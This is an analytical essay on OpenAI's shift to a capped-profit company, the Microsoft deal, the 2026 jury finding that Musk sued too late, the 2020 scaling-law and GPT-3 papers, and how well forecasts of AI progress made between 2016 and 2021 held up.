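The most common complaint was that a cap of 100 times the investment was hardly a limit. TechCrunch understood why some people considered the structure "limited" in name only, and took the announcement as an admission that OpenAI was unlikely to raise enough money as a non-profit. Vice's *OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity now includes seeking profit* said it was unclear how the technology would ever earn such returns. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, which he drafted about a month after GPT-2, compared the cap to the return on a very successful early investment. Irpan is a machine-learning researcher, but judging the cap to be high did not require any knowledge of AGI.

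Ben Recht, a professor at Berkeley, went further in July. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019), he said that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were founding a non-profit for the good of mankind had been fooling themselves, and he called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project". His suspicion of the founders' commitment to the non-profit looks better now than his description of OpenAI as a vanity project, since it became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

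The main defence, from OpenAI, was that AGI, if it ever built it, would be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would still go to the non-profit. That holds if OpenAI succeeded completely and the caps survived. It does not hold if OpenAI was only moderately successful and earned a few tens of billions from ordinary software, because investors could then take their full share.

Few of these critics seem to have asked who could change the cap, though that turned out to matter at least as much as its size. A donor's lawyer could have asked this in March 2019, because OpenAI had openly reserved the right to revise the structure.

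### Karnofsky's position on the board

OpenAI's announcement listed Karnofsky on the board, along with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked there, and four other outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the new company at the time. Karnofsky had reportedly disliked the idea of a for-profit OpenAI in 2017. He may have accepted this version because the non-profit kept control, or he may have thought he could do more good by staying, and the announcement doesn't show which.

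The voting rule gave Karnofsky some potential influence. Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the first investors, and OpenAI did not explain whether that counted as a stake. If Hoffman and the three employees had all stood aside, Karnofsky would have been one of four directors voting on payouts, rather than one of eight. But the rule applied only to conflicts of interest, and it gave him no special vote on how fast to scale.

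Open Philanthropy had meanwhile lost most of the influence its money gave it over OpenAI. Probably only about $10 million was still to come, and OpenAI was now talking about billions of dollars.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

On 22 July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in it and become its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft (2019) described a multi-year partnership to build a computing platform for AGI. OpenAI said that its research needed a lot of capital and that building a product, the most obvious way to pay for it, would change its focus. It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

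In March, OpenAI had written that it was focusing exclusively on research, not commercial products, and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. Four months later it had a commercial partner for technology that fell short of AGI. This was good evidence of how quickly the need for money could change OpenAI's plans, though it would be unfair to call it a broken promise, because OpenAI had only expressed a hope and still wasn't building products itself.

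Kahn obtained several terms that were missing from the announcements. Brockman told him that Microsoft owned a significant minority stake and had an unused right to a seat on the non-profit's board. OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap. Some of the cash would probably return to Microsoft as payments for cloud computing. Brockman saw no contradiction between the deal and OpenAI's founding ideals, since OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. That was a real protection on paper, but a laboratory that depends on one company for both its computers and its largest investment would find it hard to refuse that company often.

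The announcement of OpenAI LP made this deal much easier to foresee than it had been in 2017. OpenAI had said it needed billions of dollars' worth of cloud computing, and only a few companies could supply that much. Google owned a rival laboratory, which left Microsoft and Amazon as the obvious candidates. In April 2019 an informed outsider could have given better than even odds that one of the large cloud companies would invest within two years.

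It was far less clear whether the investment would pay off. OpenAI had told Microsoft that its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that most people at Microsoft had been "very skeptical" that OpenAI's claims would come true, WTOP reported. The doubts remained even though Microsoft could question the researchers directly. Microsoft was also looking for a way to compete with Google, so the investment made sense even if its chance of success was modest.

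Scott was testifying for a defendant, and stressing the risk helped Microsoft justify its rewards. He was also recalling events seven years old. Still, a company sure of success would probably have asked for more than a minority stake, and few other companies seem to have been competing for the deal. A donor who doubted in 2019 that scaling would lead to valuable products shared that doubt with well-informed people. By March 2025, though, the partnership had brought Microsoft $9.5 billion in revenue, according to testimony reported in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

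### The verdict on what Musk knew

The jury in Musk's lawsuit had to decide a related question, namely by what date he should have known what OpenAI was becoming. He sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court on 5 August 2024 for unjust enrichment and for breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had misused money he gave for a charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late.

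The jury was only advisory because a judge decides claims of this kind. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had written in April that she would very probably accept a finding that Musk had sued too late, according to O'Brien (2026). She accepted the jury's finding at once and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

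The verdict form had eight questions, as MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported before deliberations began. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors answered "yes" to question 1, which asked whether the time limit barred the claim for breach of charitable trust, and to question 3, on unjust enrichment. The form's instructions were then to skip every other question, including whether anyone had broken a trust and whether Musk had himself behaved badly.

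Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so that claim would fail if he knew or should have known of the breach before 5 August 2021. He had two years to sue for unjust enrichment, which put the cut-off for that claim in August 2022. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a cut-off of November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added to the case later.

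According to *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the limitations period began when Musk knew, or should have known with reasonable diligence, that he could sue. It could therefore begin before he understood everything, if he had seen enough to make a reasonable person investigate and an investigation would have revealed the rest.

The evidence that Musk knew early was strong. He took part in the 2017 talks, heard about the capped returns in March 2018 and received draft terms that August. OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, in a post that mentioned him by name, and *Fortune* reported the Microsoft deal four months later. His direct donations had ended in 2017, and OpenAI had spent the money long before the cut-off, as the defendants argued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

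Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until the 2023 Microsoft deal removed the profit caps. This was a serious argument, because a capped company under a non-profit's control might have been consistent with the charity's purpose, and he would then have had no reason to see a breach in 2019. According to Daily Journal, the judge twice refused to dismiss the case over timing because the two sides disagreed about the facts. The jurors rejected Musk's account, but the verdict form did not require them to name the event that should have alerted him.

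They also left open whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, and Coates put its value to the non-profit at around $200 billion. Musk's lawyer compared the company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Musk's damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the $38 million Musk gave, about 3,500 times as much. If Musk had invested the same sum in the first round, the cap would have limited his return to $3.8 billion.

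Musk said he would appeal, but the case was not ready for one because his unfair competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a final judgment on the first part alone, which federal rules allow when there is no good reason to wait. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case into August 2026, reports that the judge had issued no such judgment and Musk had filed no notice of appeal. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. xAI's appeal that summer was in a separate case about trade secrets. Fortune reported that the judge suggested Musk would find an appeal hard to win, because the date on which he should have known is a question of fact.

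### Why notice is different from foresight

The jury had to decide whether Musk should have noticed, by August 2021, something that had already happened. OpenAI had announced its for-profit company more than two years earlier. A funder choosing whether to give in 2017 had to estimate the chance of something that might never happen. Someone could have made a sensible forecast in 2017 and still have failed to notice later what they should have.

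Musk was also far better informed than most donors, so the finding that he should have known by 2021 is little evidence of what a donor who only read the website should have known. Inside information weakened Musk's lawsuit because it made the time limit for suing start earlier. A funder who had such information and kept giving without asking for conditions also has more to explain.

The difference matters most for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky very probably knew of the for-profit plan by September 2017, so it is fairer to question the payments made after that than the original grant. Tallinn had no comparable notice until March 2019, unless someone at OpenAI told him privately.

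## The scaling-law papers and GPT-3 in 2020

By 2020 OpenAI had stated on its website that it wanted billions of dollars for computing, but it was much harder to tell how good a model that money would buy. OpenAI's researchers published most of that year's public evidence on this question. In January they published formulas for predicting loss, and in May they described GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

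### Three power laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes to predict the next token and measured how the loss changed. Dario Amodei guided the project. Most of the models were Transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that OpenAI had used for GPT-1 and GPT-2. A Transformer, unlike an LSTM, can draw directly on every earlier token in a passage.

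Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from an expanded version of GPT-2's collection of web pages. They left embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, out of the parameter counts because the curves were cleaner without them.

The loss fell as a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two did not limit performance. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the exponents.

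| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | 5.1% | 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | −0.095 | 6.4% | 1,500 times |
| Training compute | −0.050 | 3.4% | 1 million times |

The raw runs gave an exponent of −0.057 for compute. But Kaplan and colleagues had trained most of the models with the same batch size, which wastes some compute. They corrected for this, got −0.050 and recommended that figure for predictions.

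For parameters, the fitted curve is

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076

The predicted loss is 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, and 1.60, or 30% lower, for one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. Perplexity falls from about 10 to about 5. This prediction assumes that the larger model has enough text to learn from and that the curve holds up to a hundred times the size of the largest model Kaplan and colleagues had trained.

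### Compute as a budget

Hestness and his colleagues at Baidu had mainly measured the effect of more data. Kaplan and colleagues studied how to divide a compute budget between model size and number of training tokens. The budget fixes the product of the two, so a laboratory only has to choose the balance between them. Before spending the money, it can predict the loss of the best model it could train.

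"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that "big models may be more important than big data" and advised spending most of any increase in compute on model size. With ten times as much compute, a laboratory should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. The paper also advised stopping training early, at a loss about 10% above the level that the model would eventually reach. It assumed that researchers usually trained to within 2% of that level. By its estimate, stopping early with a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

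The measurements covered more than a millionfold range in model size and about a hundred-millionfold range in compute, while Baidu's language curves had covered a 400-fold range of data. Across the models measured, the details of the Transformer hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. For text, a power law also fitted much better than a logarithm, which supports Baidu's side of its disagreement with Google's researchers. The evidence on data was weakest, because it covered only a thousandfold range and fitted the trend badly at the lower end.

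Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their formulas had to fail. If the amount of training text grew as slowly as they advised, the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The two predictions cross at about 10,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7. They warned that these figures could be ten times too high or too low. They had seen no sign of the trends bending, but they wrote that without a theory of why the trends were straight, it was difficult to know when to trust the formulas.

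"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" thanks Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, so at least one person there very probably knew the results before the public did. Knowing early gave little advantage in this case, because the paper was soon free to read.

### GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest is GPT-3. They followed Kaplan's advice and used far fewer tokens than was usual for models of that size, about 1.7 per parameter for GPT-3. They trained the models on a computer cluster that Microsoft provided.

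*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop-days, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That agrees with the rule of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 175 billion × 300 billion). GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017. If the largest training runs had kept growing elevenfold a year, the rate OpenAI charted in 2018, the largest run of 2020 would have used several hundred times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Branwen put GPT-3's cost at roughly $5 million, half of what Open Philanthropy had been giving OpenAI each year.

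GPT-3's loss was close to the forecast. For its 3,640 petaflop-days of training compute, Kaplan's compute formula predicts 1.76, and the curve that OpenAI later fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller versions gives 1.73. That is about 25% below GPT-2's loss. The parameter formula predicts a 30% reduction, and the actual one was probably smaller because OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to the end of its learning curve. The comparison is approximate because the two papers used different mixtures of text. Brown and colleagues reported that the trend had continued through another hundredfold increase in compute with only a slight departure, if any.

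GPT-3's most surprising ability was learning a task from a few examples. GPT-1 had needed further training on labelled examples of each task. Brown and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 a text containing 10 to 100 examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new case to complete, without changing its parameters. In the table below, "no examples" means that GPT-3 received only an instruction or the question.

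| Test | Task | Previous best | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | guess the last word of a passage | 68.0% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA | answer trivia questions | 68.0% | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| StoryCloze | choose the ending of a short story | 91.8% | 83.2% | 87.7% |
| HellaSwag | choose the most sensible continuation | 85.6% | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| WebQuestions | answer factual questions | 45.5% | 14.4% | 41.5% |
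| Natural Questions | answer factual questions | 44.5% | 14.6% | 29.9% |

GPT-3 lost on four of the six tests. But most of the systems it lost to had been trained specifically for the task, and the best system on the three question-answering tests could also look up answers in a collection of 21 million documents.

Accuracy on TriviaQA and the average over 42 tests both rose very smoothly with model size. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduced that average and noted that GPT-3 still trailed the best specialised systems on SuperGLUE and SQuAD2, two well-known language tests. However, on LAMBADA, adding examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10, so a researcher who had tested only small models would have concluded that examples lowered accuracy. GPT-3 also did poorly on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another,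 and on some reading tests. The loss was therefore a good guide to average performance but not to performance on any particular task.

Brown and colleagues admitted that a bug had left parts of some tests in the training text, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. The training text seems to have included a significant minority of the LAMBADA test. They estimated that this had little effect on the LAMBADA score, but outsiders could not check the estimate because they did not have the model or its training data.

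### Pictures, video and mathematics

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, repeated the measurements in October on images, video, pictures with captions, and mathematics problems. The same kind of Transformer worked for all of them, with a slightly different formula:

loss = floor + (constant / size)^exponent

The floor is the unavoidable error that the Baidu team had expected but not reached. For tiny images of 8 by 8 pixels, the floor was 3.12, the constant 80 and the exponent 0.24. By this formula, a model with a million parameters is 0.10 above the floor and one with a billion is only 0.02 above it, with almost nothing left to learn. For text, Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a floor even with GPT-3's results, which suggests that language models still had much room to improve.

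In one of their experiments, they took models trained to predict images and trained them further to classify photographs from ImageNet. Classification kept improving with model size, even at sizes where the prediction loss had almost stopped falling. A laboratory that judged its models only by the loss could therefore have stopped scaling too early.

The mathematics results were less encouraging. Henighan and colleagues tested the models on problems harder than those in the training data. Larger models did better on them, but only by as much as their better scores on problems like the training ones would suggest. This gives some support to Gary Marcus's 2018 argument that deep learning handles unfamiliar situations badly.

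### The scaling hypothesis and its critics

Branwen (2020) dated his essay 28 May, the day GPT-3 appeared, but he kept adding to it, including a passage from late October. In the essay he defends what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a network design that can grow, they can train ever larger versions on varied data, and more and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge without further big ideas.

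Branwen argued that a model can cut its loss a great deal by learning which letters are common and how to spell. To predict text better, it then has to learn grammar, and after that to keep track of facts, such as whether a character in a story is still alive. Each of these later skills lowers the average loss only slightly. Branwen calculated that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, while people reading English are uncertain by about 0.7 bits per character. If he is right, small improvements late in training could reflect a large part of what people mean by understanding.

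Branwen wrote that the argument had always felt to him like a magic trick, because it shows that a perfect text predictor would have to be intelligent but not that anyone could train one. Training one might have required more text than exists. He had expected the curves to bend before 100 billion parameters, and he knew of nobody who had made numerical predictions of which abilities would appear at which loss.

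He also mistakenly exaggerated the result. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure uses logarithms to base 2 and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the fall is 25%.

Branwen wrote that OpenAI needed investors because it had bet on scaling, but he thought it unlikely that many other organisations would change their plans because of GPT-3. At the end of October he noted that nobody else had published a model of the usual kind with more than 17 billion parameters. A reader who relied on him in 2020 would have expected OpenAI to keep scaling but might have underestimated how soon a race would begin.

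Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3. Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, that the usual response was to scoff at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains. He is not a neutral witness, but there were reasonable grounds for doubt. Just before GPT-3, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling the size of the best language models had improved scores on the LAMBADA test by only 1.5 points, and concluded that more hardware and data were "not the path forward". GPT-3 was about ten times as large as the best earlier model and scored 8 points higher without examples, or about 2.4 points per doubling. Their conclusion was premature for that test, though GPT-3's different training text may explain part of the gain.

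A deeper objection was that a model could become better at producing text that looks like reasoning without becoming better at reasoning. A later post, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, made this argument bluntly and predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. The 2020 scores could not settle the question. Kaplan and colleagues had said that someone would have to check whether lower loss kept improving performance on tasks that matter, and GPT-3 had done well on some of these tasks and badly on others.

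The lack of a theory was perhaps the most serious problem for forecasters. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021), a DeepMind researcher, called theoretical understanding of the scaling laws "largely lacking". Standard theory for models of fixed size gives exponents of 1/2 or 1, far larger than those OpenAI had measured. Hutter studied the simplest program he could think of, which memorises labelled words and makes errors only on words it hasn't seen. If word frequencies follow a power law, as they roughly do in ordinary text, the program's error also falls as a power law, with a small exponent. Other distributions can produce quite different curves. His toy model shows how small exponents can arise, but it doesn't show that the error of real language models would keep following a power law.

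Researchers who had studied GPT-3 closely tended to be more optimistic. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a discussion among them and reports that several expected the trends to continue for models much larger than GPT-3. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so this is weaker evidence than the same view from outsiders.

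### What OpenAI had wrong about data

The advice to put most of the compute into size was mistaken. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, and it beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a large range of tests.

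The table shows what each group's results imply for someone who doubles the size of a model.

| Research | Increase in text when model size doubles |
|---|---|
| Baidu, 2017 | about 2.7 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | about 1.3 times |
| Henighan and colleagues, October 2020 | about 1.3 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 2 times |

Baidu's figure measures something slightly different, because its researchers looked for the best model for a given amount of data rather than compute. But Kaplan and colleagues mentioned the disagreement in their paper, so a careful reader in January 2020 could have seen that the advice was disputed. Henighan and colleagues were much too confident when they wrote that their results strongly suggested slower growth in data "even allowing for significant errors or deviations".

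Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour model size already looked odd beside the exponents. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a given increase in data lowers the loss more than the same increase in parameters. They favoured size anyway because larger models learned more from each token. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the error to their studying mostly small models and leaving out the embedding parameters, which make up most of a small model's total. One of Kaplan's small Transformers had about 6.4 million embedding parameters and 0.4 million others. When the same two choices are applied to simulated models that follow Hoffmann's formula, the result is almost exactly Kaplan's advice.

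A common rule of thumb since Chinchilla is 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, GPT-3's compute could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, so GPT-3 was more than three times too large. OpenAI's mistake made scaling look less effective than it was. The point where Kaplan's formulas broke down may also have been partly a result of the advice, since the curves cross only because the training text grows so slowly under it.

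Later work has mostly supported the correction. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) lists several replications, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of data to model size stays nearly constant because the exponents for the two are almost equal. In *Skaling* (2026), a formula of Hoffmann's type accounts for more than 99% of the variation in loss across several full sets of training runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that this type of formula predicts new runs better than Kaplan's. Smooth scaling has held up well in published experiments, but the leading laboratories publish too little about their largest models for outsiders to test it on those models.

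### What a funder could responsibly conclude during 2020

In January 2020 a funder could reasonably have expected a hundred times more compute to lower the loss by about 20%. An 80% chance that the trend would hold that far seems fair, up from about 70% at the end of 2018, mainly because the new measurements covered such a wide range. The funder could not have known what the better model would be able to do, but could sensibly have guessed that there was an even chance it would be clearly useful to people outside research.

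Kaplan's results were immediately relevant to Open Philanthropy, which made its largest grant to MIRI the following month. Its advisers had expected little from MIRI's work if deep learning produced transformative AI early. The results made that scenario somewhat more likely, which was a reason to examine the grant more closely, but not a decisive reason to refuse it, since nobody knew how a language model's loss related to transformative AI.

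By June the evidence was clearly better. OpenAI had published a formula for predicting a model's loss in January, and the results it published in May from a much larger model, GPT-3, matched the formula closely. GPT-3 could also do things that its designers had not trained it to do. A funder might now have put the chance that loss would fall as predicted at 90% for another tenfold increase in compute and 75% for a hundredfold increase. GPT-3 had beaten specialised systems on some tests, but its uses outside the laboratory were still mostly demonstrations, and a funder who concluded that scaling alone would lead to AGI would have gone far beyond the evidence.

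Henighan's paper in October showed that the curves were not peculiar to text. By December a funder could expect laboratories to scale up image and video models as well, and costs to rise accordingly. A run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would have cost about $500 million at the same prices, nearly four times all the donations to OpenAI's non-profit. Cheaper chips and better methods would reduce the bill, but probably not by enough for philanthropists to pay it year after year. Anyone thinking of backing a new laboratory that meant to train the largest models should have assumed that it, too, would need big investors within a few years.

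## Forecasts made between 2016 and 2021, checked against what happened

Forecasts made at the time are better evidence of what a careful funder should have believed in 2016 or 2020 than estimates made today, because the forecasters didn't know what would happen next. These forecasts include a survey of researchers, a long report by a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, a contest with prizes and a story about the years up to 2026.

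### What researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The team asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave this a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061 (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). Karnofsky's forecast from the same spring, at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, was therefore not extreme by the standards of the field.

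The 2061 date is less reliable than it looks. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. The two should happen at about the same time, but the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance was 2138 for occupations. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. Answers did not clearly differ by seniority or number of citations, so a funder could not have settled the matter by asking the most eminent people.

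Researchers' 50% date hardly changed over the next three years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reported a second survey from late 2019, after GPT-2, in which the date was 2060, though respondents expected several nearer milestones sooner than before.

The 2016 survey also covered 32 specific tasks, and some of those forecasts have now come due.

| Task | Year with a 50% chance | What happened |
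|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft 2, a strategy game, half the time | 2022 | DeepMind's program reached the top league in 2019 but never clearly met this standard |
| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | Language models could do it by about 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | about 2026 | Roughly 2022, with ChatGPT |
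| Match the best students in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest | about 2050 | Probably reached by 2026 |

The respondents' forecasts were too late for writing and mathematics and too early for laundry. Grace and colleagues asked a random group of only 24 to 45 respondents about each task. Averaging the answers within a group did not correct either error, perhaps because most researchers agreed on which tasks were hard.

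### Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy

In 2020 Open Philanthropy had its own long forecast, a 169-page report by its researcher Ajeya Cotra. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her method has four steps:

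1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody had built one, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a brain does while a child grows up, or the cost of training a neural network as large as a brain.
2. Estimate how quickly better methods will reduce that requirement.
3. Estimate how quickly the price of compute will fall.
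4. Estimate how much the richest organisations will spend on a single training run.

Transformative AI becomes possible in the year when someone can afford more compute than it requires. Every step of the estimate is uncertain, so the forecast is a probability for each year.

The first step is the hardest. A common estimate is that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years, which is only three times the training compute of GPT-3. That seems too little to train transformative AI, since GPT-3 came nowhere near transforming the economy, so much larger requirements deserved most of the probability.

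A simplified version with round numbers (they are not Cotra's) shows how the parts combine. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and cost roughly $5 million. Suppose the price of compute halves every two and a half years, better methods halve the compute needed at the same rate, and spending on the largest run grows steadily to $300 billion by 2050. Cheaper compute then contributes a factor of 4,096, better methods another 4,096 and higher spending 60,000. The product is about 10¹², enough to train a system that would have needed 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. The rate at which methods improve is doubtful, and if they halved the compute needed every year instead, the date would move from 2050 to about 2041.

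The report estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's review, *Biological Anchors*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the method and expected AI earlier. He argued, roughly, that the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to how much a program built quite differently would need.

In August 2022 Cotra moved towards him. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) brought her median forward from about 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, now thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. Only the faster progress was clearly new evidence. The other two reasons look like conclusions someone could have reached in 2020.

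People still disagree about why the first date was so late. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten blame Cotra's estimate of how much methods would improve, and others suspect that she felt pressure to give a respectable-sounding answer. One reader pointed out that her revision listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher estimate of that improvement. This makes the first explanation less convincing, but it doesn't show that she felt social pressure. Neither of her median dates has arrived, so nobody can score the forecast yet.

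### Extrapolating from GPT-3

In July 2020, Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that the world might be in an "overhang", meaning that people had been able to build far more powerful AI for some time without realising it. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, with "timelines measured in months".

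The larger projects took years to arrive. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok-2 in 2024 with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 100 times as much as GPT-3. GPT-4, released in March 2023, may have used nearly as much, but OpenAI has not published the figure. Jones was right that companies could afford such models and would want them, but he overestimated how fast large companies act, even when the technical case is public.

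Lukas Finnveden was more cautious. He put the test scores of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions on one scale, from random guessing to the best possible result, and compared them with each model's loss. On most tests, though not on arithmetic, the scores rose smoothly as the loss fell. Since OpenAI's formulas predicted the loss of larger models, he could project their scores too. He thought about 10²⁷ FLOP, some 3,000 times GPT-3's compute, might be enough to match the error rates of paid online workers on the tests most similar to predicting the next word. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023) later collected this work with two follow-ups.

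That figure depended on OpenAI's advice about how to divide compute between model size and data, which DeepMind corrected in 2022. A commenter on Finnveden's first follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, estimated by eye from DeepMind's graphs that 10²⁵ FLOP would now do what had seemed to need 10²⁷. If that is even roughly right, Finnveden's compute estimate was up to 100 times too high. His reasoning was sound, but forecasts made from trends usually leave out the discovery of better training methods.

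### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers whose views had persuaded Karnofsky in 2016, ran a better-controlled test. In August 2021 his research group paid for a contest on Hypermind, a forecasting website. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the predictions for the first year with the results.

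| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition problems for high-school students | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exams, up to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2: recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial: classifying images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Two of the four results, MATH and MMLU, fell outside the range that the forecasters had thought 90% likely.

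The forecast for MATH was wrong partly because of timing. Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June, the day the contest closed. The best score before that was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had closed a day earlier. But the same forecasters had predicted 21% for 2023, when the actual score was 69.6%, and had not expected any model to pass 50% until 2025.

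Weak incentives and the website's limits may also have played a part. Each test had a prize pool of $5,000 for 60 or 70 people over four years, an average of about $80 each, and the website sometimes stopped entrants from giving wide enough ranges. Steinhardt therefore paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, who could enter any range they liked. They gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed 50% by 2026.

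In 2021, Steinhardt, who helped create the test, found the crowd's forecast of 52% for 2025 surprisingly high. But there was some evidence at the time for a wider range. One reader of his 2022 post recalled that scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. Scores on new tests often jump because few people have yet tried hard to do well on them.

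Some forecasters learned from the miss. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his prediction and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting website, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again set their range for MMLU far too low. In a separate tournament, forecasters with excellent records on world events also underestimated progress, and AI specialists did better.

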